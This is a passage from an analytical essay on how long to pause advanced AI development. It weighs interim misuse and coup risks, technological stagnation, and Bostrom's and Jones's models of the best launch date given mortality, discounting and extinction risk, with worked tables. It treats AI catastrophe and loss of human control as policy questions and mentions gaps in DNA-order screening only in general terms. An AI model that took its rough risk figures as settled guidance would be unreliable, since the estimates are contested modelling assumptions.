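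Most of these examples require much better AI than exists now. Drones are already important in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but Amodei notes that they aren't yet fully autonomous. Pausing development before AI can replace soldiers and police would keep the danger fairly low, while pausing later would leave those tools with whoever controlled them for as long as the pause lasted. A badly designed pause could also make a coup more likely. Bostrom expects that exempting national security work would shift AI development into the military, with less openness and less democratic oversight.

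Amodei's most alarming case is a country whose AI no other country can match. A long pause would reduce this risk, because other countries could catch up while the leading ones stopped. But it would do little to protect citizens whose own government had already turned AI against them.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their societies without a war or a coup, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does more of the work, those institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does as its owner asks.

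A pause wouldn't stop this process immediately, because companies take years to adopt existing technology. They could keep replacing workers with today's AI long after development had stopped. The extent of the process would depend on what that AI could do. If a large share of important work still required people, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

No estimate of the yearly hazard is available for this danger, and a constant rate would describe it badly. Voters and legislators would lose influence slowly, so they would have time to notice and respond, at least in the early stages. But they might wait until they had too little influence left to reverse the loss.

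### Whether the danger can fall during a pause

Interim risk can fall over time, because people can use existing AI to protect themselves. According to AISI, defenders of computer systems report significant advances in using recent models to find weaknesses. Epoch AI reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

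A pause might help these defenders more than attackers. If AI stops improving, defenders can use the best available model to find and repair flaws without preparing for a stronger attacker every few months. The remaining flaws should become harder to find. In that case, the tenth year of a pause would carry less cyber risk than the first, provided organisations installed the repairs.

Defence is harder in biology because, as Amodei explains, a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment require people to organise a response quickly. He thinks better technology might eventually favour the defenders, but for now he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

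Much of that prevention doesn't require stronger AI. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The US federal government doesn't require them to screen orders. AI companies can also run classifiers to block dangerous answers, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. The specialists who forecast a 1.5% yearly chance of a major epidemic thought that mandatory screening and strong safeguards on AI models would reduce it to about 0.4%. If they are right, governments could remove most of the added risk during a pause.

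Such safeguards work poorly on *open models*, whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the protections and nobody can recall the copies. If the leading companies paused, open models could continue to catch up with them, so dangerous abilities would spread. This makes a pause riskier than it first appears, but if the leaders kept going, open models would follow them to still more dangerous abilities.

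The argument from interim risk is weaker when advanced AI isn't ready to launch, because ending a pause would first lead to stronger systems that still couldn't make the world safe. Suppose today's AI adds 0.1% risk a year, and continuing development means two years at 0.3% and two years at 1% before a launch, for a total of 2.6%. A five-year pause now would add 0.5%. The extra research would offset that if it cut the later interim risk by a fifth, even if it didn't make the launch any safer. The same pause in the final stage would add 5%.

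### If death rates change around the arrival of AGI

Bostrom examines how a more dangerous world would change how long a pause would be best for people alive today. If death rates shift sharply when AGI first becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than to fall. Near-AGI systems could spread new weapons or raise the stakes enough to cause a major war, while new medicines would have to go through long clinical trials before reaching most of the world.

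In one variation, the yearly death rate doubles from one in 40 to one in 20 once AGI-capable systems exist. In another, it falls to one in 1,400, the rate he assumes after a successful launch. The table gives the best pause length in each case, assuming capable systems already exist and safety progress slows to 5% a year after the initial burst.

| Launch risk at the start | Usual death rate | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 |
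|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 20% | 16 months | 6.6 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 16 months | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5 years | 24.7 years |

Bostrom calls the effect of doubled mortality fairly modest. It shortens most of the pauses but doesn't eliminate any of them, because safety progress is fastest in the first months, when even an impatient decision-maker would want to wait. His model also discounts future benefits by 3% a year. Mortality and discounting together reduce the value of delayed benefits by 5.5% a year, and doubling the death rate raises this only to 8%. The effect can be larger in other scenarios, such as when AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 95%, where doubling mortality cuts the best pause from five years to 16 months.

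Doubling the death rate is an extreme assumption, equivalent to about 200 million extra deaths a year or a 2.5% yearly chance of an event that kills everyone. The forecast increase in major epidemics would add an average of only about 120,000 deaths a year, even if each epidemic killed ten million people. On present evidence, people who care only about those now alive have little reason to shorten a pause because of interim risk.

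The result is very different if the extra 2.5% is a risk of extinction and humanity's survival is the only aim. The extra risk would then be at least 25 times the plausible background hazard, rather than doubling an already high death rate. In the earlier example with a 20% launch risk and 10% yearly progress, the best choice under Binder's rule would then be to launch immediately.

If mortality fell instead, people alive today would do better to wait much longer for a dangerous system to become safe. With an 80% launch risk, the best pause rises from 6.3 to 18 years, and to almost 34 years if the discount rate is 1.5%. Expecting mortality to fall soon could also justify a longer wait. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, and waiting 50 years for AGI then carries a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He notes that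 such a breakthrough might come from AI that falls short of AGI, so the limited systems that make a pause dangerous could also make it easier to accept.

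## Stagnation as a reason to hasten AI

Some people want advanced AI soon because they expect technological progress to stall without it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Without advanced AI, progress will slow down severely.
2. A stagnant humanity would spend longer exposed to existing dangers, or would be less able to deal with them.
3. Advanced AI would restore progress.
4. Nothing safer would restore it in time.

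MacAskill argued for the first two in *What We Owe The Future*. In 2022 he put the chance of stagnation this century at 35%, counting only a slowdown in economic growth not caused by a global catastrophe. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put it at 5%, with individual estimates from 1% to 10%. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* overstates his 35% forecast by treating his argument as a claim that stagnation is inevitable, but it correctly identifies the argument's two premises, that innovation keeps getting harder and that people have fewer children as countries get richer. MacAskill didn't conclude that anyone should hasten AI. He wrote that he didn't know whether speeding it up would be good or bad.

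### Whether progress is slowing

The best evidence concerns how much effort progress takes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across various industries, products and firms. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up applied the same method outside the United States and found the same decline in results relative to effort. MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity has grown no faster than before.

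Chip density kept doubling because companies kept hiring researchers, so these findings don't show that progress has slowed. Progress would start to slow if the number of researchers stopped growing.

Whether ideas are "harder" to find also depends on the measure. Bloom and colleagues divide percentage growth by the number of researchers. Suppose 100 researchers add one unit a year to an output of 100. If they still add one unit a year when output reaches 200, growth has fallen from 1% to 0.5% and their measured productivity has halved, though each contributes as much as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. That is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't change the forecast, since growth rates in this example still fall unless somebody hires more researchers.

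Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if the population shrinks. In his model the growth rate of knowledge is

g = α × N^λ × A^(−β),

where N is the population, A is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra people add to research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant population, knowledge grows without limit, though ever more slowly. If the population falls by a fixed percentage each year, knowledge levels off. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stop rising while the people gradually disappear.

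As an illustration, Jones assumes initial growth of 1% a year and a population that shrinks by 1% a year. With values of β and λ from Bloom and colleagues, income per person ends up 60% to 90% higher than today. If ideas don't get harder to find, it ends up 170% higher. He reports that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level in the first case and about 250 years in the second, but those times fit a population decline of 0.5% a year. For a 1% decline, his formulas give 49 to 73 years and about 97 years, so the slowdown still takes generations.

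Fertility is already low enough for this to matter eventually. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman. Jones used United Nations figures from 2019, which were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.4 for Japan. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* has lower figures for all three, including about 1.0 for China, and a world average of about 2.2. But it projects that the world's population will keep growing until the mid-2080s. The number of researchers could grow for even longer if more people in poorer countries get the chance to become scientists.

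Evidence that discoveries have become less important is weaker. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it had built on. Average disruptiveness fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute most of that fall to missing data. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score, and older papers are more likely to have references missing from the data. When Holst and colleagues excluded papers with no recorded references, the decline largely disappeared.

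American business dynamism has fallen too, with new firms dropping from about 13% of all firms in the late 1970s to about 8% in the 2010s. Jones cites several studies suggesting that slower labour force growth explains a substantial part of this decline. To that extent, the decline is another effect of demography and shouldn't count as separate evidence that innovation is failing.

So the first premise is plausible as a claim about the next century or two. Without AI, growth would probably slow as the supply of new researchers ran out. None of this evidence suggests that growth will stop suddenly in the next few decades.

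### How dangerous a stagnant world would be

MacAskill worries that stagnation would leave humanity stuck for a long time with the power to destroy itself and without the means to protect itself. His estimate of how long stagnation would last depends mainly on a small chance that it would last extremely long. If it has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its expected length is about 1,200 years. The table shows the chance of an existential catastrophe during such a stagnation for three constant hazard rates, all within the range given earlier for risks other than AI.

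| Hazard per year | Over 200 years | Over 10,000 years | With MacAskill's odds for the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 63% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 18% | More than 99.9% | 26% |

In the middle row, more than three-quarters of the danger comes from the 10% chance of a 10,000-year stagnation. Multiplying 8.1% by MacAskill's 35% estimate of the chance of stagnation gives an overall risk of about 2.8%. Using the Samotsvety forecast of 5% instead gives 0.4%.

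Stagnation could last 10,000 years only if no society anywhere broke out of it. Will MacAskill says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if only one of thousands of societies is growing, it eventually becomes the whole economy. A society with 1% of the world's output that grew by 2% a year while the rest stagnated would match their combined output after about 230 years. Jones similarly mentions that groups with unusually high fertility might eventually outnumber everyone else.

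MacAskill replies in the book that societies are becoming more alike. A single global culture might turn against science, especially under a world government, and a smaller population would produce fewer exceptions. These are reasons to take a stagnation of several centuries seriously, but they seem much too weak to support a one-in-ten chance that it would last 10,000 years, because the culture would have to stay hostile to science for longer than any culture has ever lasted.

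A stagnant society would also invent fewer new weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rightly criticise models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe even when dangerous technology already exists. Nuclear arsenals would remain, and knowledge of how to engineer pathogens would keep spreading after research had slowed. But much of the risk in forecasts for this century comes from technology not yet invented. On Ord's figures, the risk from everything except AI is 7.4% over the coming century. If stagnation held the risk at 0.01% a year, that much risk would take almost eight centuries to accumulate. Stagnation is therefore more dangerous than progress only if progress would make humanity much safer long before then.

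People who expect stagnation might spend less on safety, even before growth slows. This follows from the reasoning in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where people spend more on safety today if they expect faster growth later, because they have a more valuable future to lose. The size of this effect is unknown. People would still have their own lives to protect, and in Jones's illustration the average person would be richer than today.

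### Whether restoring progress takes advanced AI

Advanced AI would remove the shortage of researchers that causes the slowdown in Jones's model. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than 25 years, while a company can copy an AI program in minutes. Some research would still have to wait for experiments and clinical trials, but AI able to do nearly all intellectual work would surely speed up much of science.

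Much weaker AI might be enough to prevent stagnation, however. In one of Jones's two settings, β is 3 and λ is 1. Keeping knowledge growing at 1% a year then requires total research effort to rise by 3% a year, because ideas get harder to find. If the population also shrinks by 1% a year, research per person has to rise by 4% a year, doubling about every 17 years. Software that took over routine analysis, coding and literature searches could plausibly provide one or two such doublings without being able to replace scientists.

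Measured gains in 2025 were mixed. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomised trial in which 16 programmers worked on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In the trial by Hong and colleagues described earlier, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core laboratory tasks.

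Those trials probably understate what AI can do now, because newer models are much more capable, as AISI's hacking tests in 2026 showed. Still, completing well-defined tasks is only part of research, and a doubling across all of science would be a far larger change than these results establish. The results do suggest that the tools are improving quickly compared with a slowdown that takes decades.

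Any evidence that AI speeds up research before it becomes advanced weakens the case for hastening AI, because it makes stagnation less likely during a pause. Scientists could keep using existing models after developers stopped training stronger ones, and many laboratories would take years to adopt the existing models fully. However, keeping capable models in use would also mean living with their interim risk.

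Stagnation also has remedies that don't involve AI. In the interview, MacAskill measures research effort as the number of people multiplied by the share of them who work in research and development. Roughly one person in 1,000 worldwide is a researcher. If that share rose by 4% a year, it would offset the decline in the example above for about 58 years, by which time one person in 100 would be a researcher. This optimistically assumes that the new researchers would be as good as the present ones, but governments could also fund talented people who now lack the chance to do research.

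Raising fertility is slower, because the additional children wouldn't start doing research for a generation. Jones also finds that even the best policy can fail to restore lasting growth once the population has been shrinking for long enough. Governments therefore have a good reason to address low fertility within the next few generations, but this doesn't require them to build advanced AI within the next few years.

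### Comparing the time scales

The next table uses the same setting of Jones's model. It assumes that the population starts shrinking by 1% a year immediately, and that neither AI nor a larger share of researchers helps. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since the UN expects the world's population to grow for about another sixty years. The second column shows how far income per person falls behind that of a world that keeps growing by 1% a year. The last column shows the chance of catastrophe at a background hazard of 0.01% a year.

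| Length of delay | Shortfall in income per person at the end | Chance of catastrophe during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 30 years | 10% | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 21% | 0.5% |
| 100 years | 48% | 1.0% |

A 10% shortfall after thirty years would be a real loss, but people would still be about 21% richer than they are today. The delays that developers chose in 2026 lasted between 11 days and a few months, too short for stagnation to have any noticeable effect.

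Binder's rule already includes the background hazard of every year spent waiting, so the last column isn't an additional harm from stagnation. Counting the same years again as time lost to stagnation would make delay look twice as dangerous. Stagnation makes delay more dangerous only if it raises the hazard, slows safety research or prolongs the delay. If it doubled the hazard from 0.01% to 0.02% a year, the best wait in the earlier example, with a 20% launch risk and 10% yearly safety progress, would fall from 53 years to 46, which is a reason to launch somewhat sooner but still decades from now. Safety research is still a small field, and its growth over the next decade or two depends far more on funding than on the birth rate.

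The expected stagnation of about 1,200 years is relevant to a pause only if the pause leads to it. Normally a pause would end with the launch of advanced AI, which would restore progress according to the argument's third premise. Suppose a thirty-year pause had a 1% chance of leading to the stagnation MacAskill describes. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, that would add about 0.08 percentage points of risk, compared with the 19 points gained by waiting in the same example. If the chance were 50%, it would add about four points, a serious increase but still much smaller than the gain.

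In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his view since writing the book on when advanced AI would arrive, and that he took an early arrival quite seriously. If developers could build it within the next decade, a thirty-year pause would delay it to the 2060s at the latest, still about twenty years before the UN expects the world's population to peak.

The argument from stagnation counts mainly against a ban meant to last for centuries, or one that nobody has the power to end. It also counts against a pause of fifty years or more if populations shrink throughout and governments do nothing else to support research. The argument is stronger against a ban that also stops scientists from using limited AI, even a shorter one, because such a ban would remove one of the main remedies for stagnation.

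## Deaths from aging and disease as a cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI could stop people dying of old age and disease, getting it a year sooner would prevent most of a year's deaths. Unlike the argument from stagnation, this argument applies to short delays as much as to long ones.

If a successful launch would end nearly all deaths at once and a failed one would kill everybody, then lowering the risk of a failed launch by 0.75 percentage points saves about as many lives, on average, as are lost in a year of waiting. The exact figure is a little lower, since some of the people who die during the wait would otherwise have died in a failed launch. At a launch risk of 20%, a year's delay has to lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost during it.

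At first, a year of safety research could easily reduce the risk enough to make up for the deaths caused by a year's delay. If research lowers a 20% risk by a tenth each year, as in the earlier examples, the first year removes two percentage points. Delaying such a launch by six weeks would cause about seven million more deaths. Reducing the risk by 0.07 points would make up for them, and six weeks of research at the same pace would reduce it by about 0.2. But each further year of research removes less risk. Once the risk has fallen to about 7%, another year removes only 0.7 points, which is no more than is needed to make up for that year's deaths.

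Counting deaths treats each one as an equal loss, although most people who die in a given year are old. If AI could make them young again, they would lose as much as anyone else by dying before it arrived. But suppose AI could only cure their diseases and give them ten more years each, while extinction would take 40 years of life from the average person. A year's delay would then be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points.

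### Launching now or never

Bostrom measures the cost of delay in years of life. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He assumes that a successful launch would permanently lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

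If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40. Launching now is better if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit would still be 90% if the figure were 400 years instead of 1,400, but a limit that high requires a gain of centuries. In Bostrom's alternative case, AI adds only 20 years to the average life, and the limit falls to 33%.

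The 97% figure comes from comparing only two choices, launching today and never launching, and from giving a year in the distant future the same weight as the next one. It is not the level of risk that Bostrom thinks people should accept. If they can also wait for a safer launch, they should often refuse a far smaller risk.

### The best date

Bostrom's timing model adds the choice to wait. The best wait, in years, is

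t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

Here p0 is the risk of a launch today. As before, m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

The formula gives the time that the risk takes to fall to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), the threshold described earlier for a mortal individual. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the threshold is 18.6% and the wait is

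t* = (1/0.105) × ln[0.2 × 0.130/0.0243] ≈ 0.67 years,

or about eight months. The earlier calculation set r at exactly 0.10 and gave four months. The wait is sensitive to that small difference because the starting risk is so close to the threshold.

If the initial risk is 20%, an immediate launch gives the average person an expected 1,120 more years of life (80% of 1,400), and waiting those months for the best date adds less than one year. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the launch then goes ahead with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

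One entry in Bostrom's table of waiting times seems to be a mistake. For safety progress of 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80% and 95%. The formula gives 14.3 years for 80% but about 31 years for 95%.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the assumed value of a year of life. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it. The waiting times are Bostrom's own figures for safety progress of 10% a year, and the limits in the second column follow from his assumptions.

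| Assumption added | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are worth less to those who already have many | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

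Discounting means valuing a year of life less merely because it comes later. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years with AI is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without AI are worth 18. Life with AI is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, so people should accept much less risk to get it. The discount rate also appears in the numerator of the timing formula, alongside m0 and r, which lengthens the wait. For someone who sees no reason to discount later years of life, the highest acceptable risk is still 97%.

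Doubling the quality of life after launch makes people more eager to launch, but only up to a point, because a better future also makes a failed launch a greater loss. With 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would become.

A large enough improvement in the quality of life after launch also reverses the effect of discounting. If life became ten times as good as it is now, it would be best to launch at a risk of 19% without discounting and 32% with it. People who discount the future are less willing to wait for a much better life, and here that outweighs the lower value they place on its later centuries.

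The last row accounts for people's caution about risking their lives. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He therefore adjusts the length of a life for quality, applies discounting, and treats the life's value as proportional to the result raised to the power 0.74. He takes this exponent from health economists' studies of how people value longer lives, which typically find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85.

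An exponent of 0.74 probably implies too little caution. A person with that exponent would refuse the coin flip but would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for twice as much life, and few people would take that gamble. The studies also concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether their results extend to lives of many centuries.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but if he is right, the table's exponent is far too high. Under the table's other assumptions, even someone who would rather never launch than accept a 20% risk would have an exponent of about 0.17.

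### How many people die while they wait

Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million annual deaths, over three times the actual 62 million.

The next table compares the best waits at 2.5% with those at the present rate of 0.75%, without discounting or the other changes.

| Starting risk | Yearly safety progress | Best wait at 2.5% mortality | Best wait at 0.75% mortality |
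|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 26 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

In the third row, the lower death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to eleven years and cuts the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6%. The choice of when to launch also matters much more, because waiting eleven years adds almost a century to the average person's expected life, while the best wait at a 2.5% death rate adds less than a year.

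A constant annual death rate of 0.75% is also wrong, because it would mean the average person had another 133 years to live without any help from AI. The two rates differ because people become much more likely to die as they get older, so a population can have a low death rate now even if its members have an average of only 40 years left.

Setting m0 to the death rate at the launch date is enough to allow for this, because the decision whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die in that year. How long people would have lived without AI doesn't matter, provided that success would give all of them the same 1,400 years.

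The table shows the result for people of different ages. It assumes a death rate of 1% a year at age 60 that doubles with every eight years of age, roughly the pattern in rich countries. The launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Age now | Average years left without AI | Chance of dying this year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49 | 0.07% | 19 years | 2.8% |
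| 40 | 39 | 0.18% | 14 years | 4.6% |
| 60 | 22 | 1.0% | 5 years | 12% |
| 70 | 15 | 2.4% | 8 months | 19% |
| 80 | 9 | 5.7% | None | 20% |

A 40-year-old has almost exactly the remaining lifespan that Bostrom assumes, but should wait 14 years for the launch. Bostrom's wait of eight months suits someone of about 70. He recognises that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but his main calculations treat everyone as if launch were as urgent for them as for a 70-year-old.

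The death rate for people now alive starts at about 0.75% a year and rises as they age, because the calculation leaves out anyone born later. If the rate rose by 2% a year, the best wait would be between nine and ten years, and the launch would go ahead at a risk of about 7%.

The correction also weakens the earlier argument for reaching capable systems quickly and pausing only once they exist. In that example, the faster route saved four and a half years and added about one percentage point of launch risk. At 2.5% annual mortality, around 11% of living people would die in that time, but at realistic rates only about 3.5% would. The faster route would then raise the average person's chance of surviving until after a successful launch by two percentage points instead of eight.

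Correcting the death rate changes the result less if people discount the future at 3% and expect AI to make life twice as good. The best wait for the living population is then a little over two years, but most of the reason to hurry no longer comes from deaths. Even if nobody died in the meantime, people should launch after about six years because they are impatient for the better life. Bostrom also notes that launching could eventually be best in a world without death. Deaths are therefore a weaker reason for haste than his main calculations imply, and anyone who relies on impatience instead has to defend a 3% discount rate.

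### How soon AI could extend life

All these results assume that a successful launch would give people very long lives. Curing the main diseases wouldn't be enough. Based on the table above, halving every death rate from now on would give a 60-year-old the survival prospects of a 52-year-old, or about seven more years of life. Giving 80-year-olds the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds would require cutting their death rate about eightyfold, which means stopping or reversing aging.

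Bostrom thinks superintelligence could develop treatments for aging, regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease and restore worn joints and clogged arteries. Haggstrom finds the case for haste abhorrent, but he agrees that an aligned superintelligence would have excellent prospects of radically extending life. Neither gives direct evidence, and nobody could have much yet. The claim assumes that nothing in physics or biology makes aging unavoidable and that a researcher vastly better than humans would find out how to stop it.

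Bostrom's assumption about when superintelligence would lower the death rate is harder to defend than his assumption that it could. He expects clinical trials to slow the medical benefits of near-AGI systems, yet in his model the death rate drops to its final level at the moment of a successful launch. A superintelligence could design better treatments and shorter trials, but it would still have to find out how those treatments affect the human body over time.

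Trials could establish some benefits quickly. Suppose 10,000 people aged 70 join a trial, and half receive a treatment that halves their death rate. After two years, about 250 of the untreated people would have died, compared with 130 of the treated. That difference is far too large to be chance. But a two-year trial couldn't rule out that the treatment causes a cancer that takes ten years to appear, and no short trial could show directly that anyone will live for centuries.

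A fixed lag between launch and the resulting medical treatments hardly reduces the harm from delay, because postponing the launch by a year still postpones the treatments by a year. If long lives became available twenty years after launch and people kept dying at 2.5% a year until then, the best wait before launch would rise only from eight months to ten. But the lag would change who benefits. At the death rates above, an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of living another twenty years, so most of the people with the strongest reason to hurry would die before the treatments arrived.

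Delay causes fewer deaths if some of the medical work can happen during the wait. Scientists could study aging, test early treatments and build factories before anyone launches a superintelligence. With a constant death rate of 0.75%, the best wait would rise from 11 years to about 18 if these preparations meant that each year of delay postponed the treatments by only six months.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives an older and more gradual forecast. As Haggstrom describes it, its central idea is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei expected experiments and trials to limit the pace, so he suggested a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

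In Bostrom's model, a lifespan of 150 would give the average person about 120 more years. Launching now would then beat never launching only if the risk were below two-thirds, rather than below 97%. With a 20% launch risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the best wait would be about four years, even at his high death rate of 2.5%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait would be almost 11 years. So the less AI can extend life, the longer people should wait for a safer launch.

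AI's achievements in medicine so far are much more modest. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a deadly lung-scarring disease. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. Only 71 people took part, split among four groups, so the benefit needs confirming in a larger trial. The drug took about a year and a half to design and considerably longer to test in people.

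That is one drug for one disease, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but it supports the view that faster discovery shifts the delay to later stages. Those stages can fail even when the science is settled. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat. More intelligence might help organise their care, but governments and donors could save many of them without it.

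### Other routes to longer lives

The argument for haste also needs long lives to be unavailable without superintelligence. Suppose there is a chance s that ordinary medicine or narrower AI would bring the same 1,400 years within people's lifetimes. Never launching is then much less bad, and launching now is better only if

x < 0.97 × (1 − s).

If s is 20%, the limit falls from 97% to 78%. If it is 50%, the limit is 49%.

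Bostrom's calculations for a falling death rate, described earlier, show that a breakthrough against aging could justify a much later launch. He doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is, so his main waiting times treat the chance as zero. That is reasonable for a delay of a few months, but much less so for a delay of several decades, which is long enough for ordinary research to make large advances.

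The chance of living to see treatments that slow aging also depends on age. An 80-year-old with nine years left probably wouldn't see them, but a 30-year-old with 49 years left might well, and slower aging would give her more time to wait for better treatments. Young people therefore have more reason to accept a longer delay, because they are less likely to die during it and more likely to gain long lives without taking the risk of advanced AI.

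Narrow medical AI could help both groups, for instance by finding drug targets or choosing patients for trials, without being able to act widely on its own. Its makers would still have to guard against misuse, especially in biology. But pausing the training of more general systems while keeping medical tools in use would result in fewer deaths than banning both. Any success those tools had against aging would also make it easier to wait.

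## Present people, future generations and acceptable risk

Young and old people disagree about when to launch because their chances of dying in the meantime differ. Different values can cause much larger disagreements, even among people who agree on every fact. The table is based on the same assumptions throughout: the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the background hazard is 0.01% a year, and 0.75% of the people now alive die each year.

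| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's long-term survival | 53 years | 0.1% |
| The lifespans of everyone now alive | 11 years | 6% |
| The same, with 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch | A little over 2 years | 15.5% |
| One 80-year-old's own lifespan | None | 20% |

### Future lives lost to delay

The best-known argument from the impersonal view starts from the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people that energy could support. He assumed that the local supercluster, a large group of galaxies, contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If a civilization used the energy to run simulated minds instead, the loss would be about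 10^29 potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although this argument seems to favor the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

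By the same reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in a billion. If only the deaths of people now alive count, the delay has to cut a 20% risk by about 0.6 percentage points, six million times as much.

So on the impersonal view, the lives lost to delay hardly affect the best date, and the background hazard matters far more. Even at 0.001% a year, the bottom of the plausible range, the hazard does ten thousand times as much harm as the lost year, so Binder's rule can ignore the benefit of arriving sooner. The rule needs adjusting only if humanity's future is fairly short. If that future will last 10,000 years, a year's delay loses 0.01% of it, and the best wait in the table's first row falls from 53 years to 46.

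The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since changed. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase to argue for prioritizing the far future typically mean the loss if humanity never expands, rather than the loss from expanding late.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also has a short section on the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy this future, extinction takes about 40 years from the average person, a disaster but one comparable to poverty and disease. If people now alive have even a 1% chance of living to enjoy it, they could have an enormous amount to lose from extinction, but they also need the technology to arrive before they die. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view must balance speed against safety. His 2026 paper works out that balance, so it is less of a reversal than it seems to Haggstrom, who calls its focus on living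 people very uncharacteristic.

### Trading growth against extinction

Economists often imagine a planner who cares about future people but discounts their welfare. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk such a planner should accept in return for faster growth.

In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction while it runs. The planner decides how long to run it before switching it off. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to further growth. The planner should stop when

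v(c) = g/d,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption c, g is the growth rate with AI, and d is AI's yearly extinction risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. The planner runs the AI until v reaches 10.

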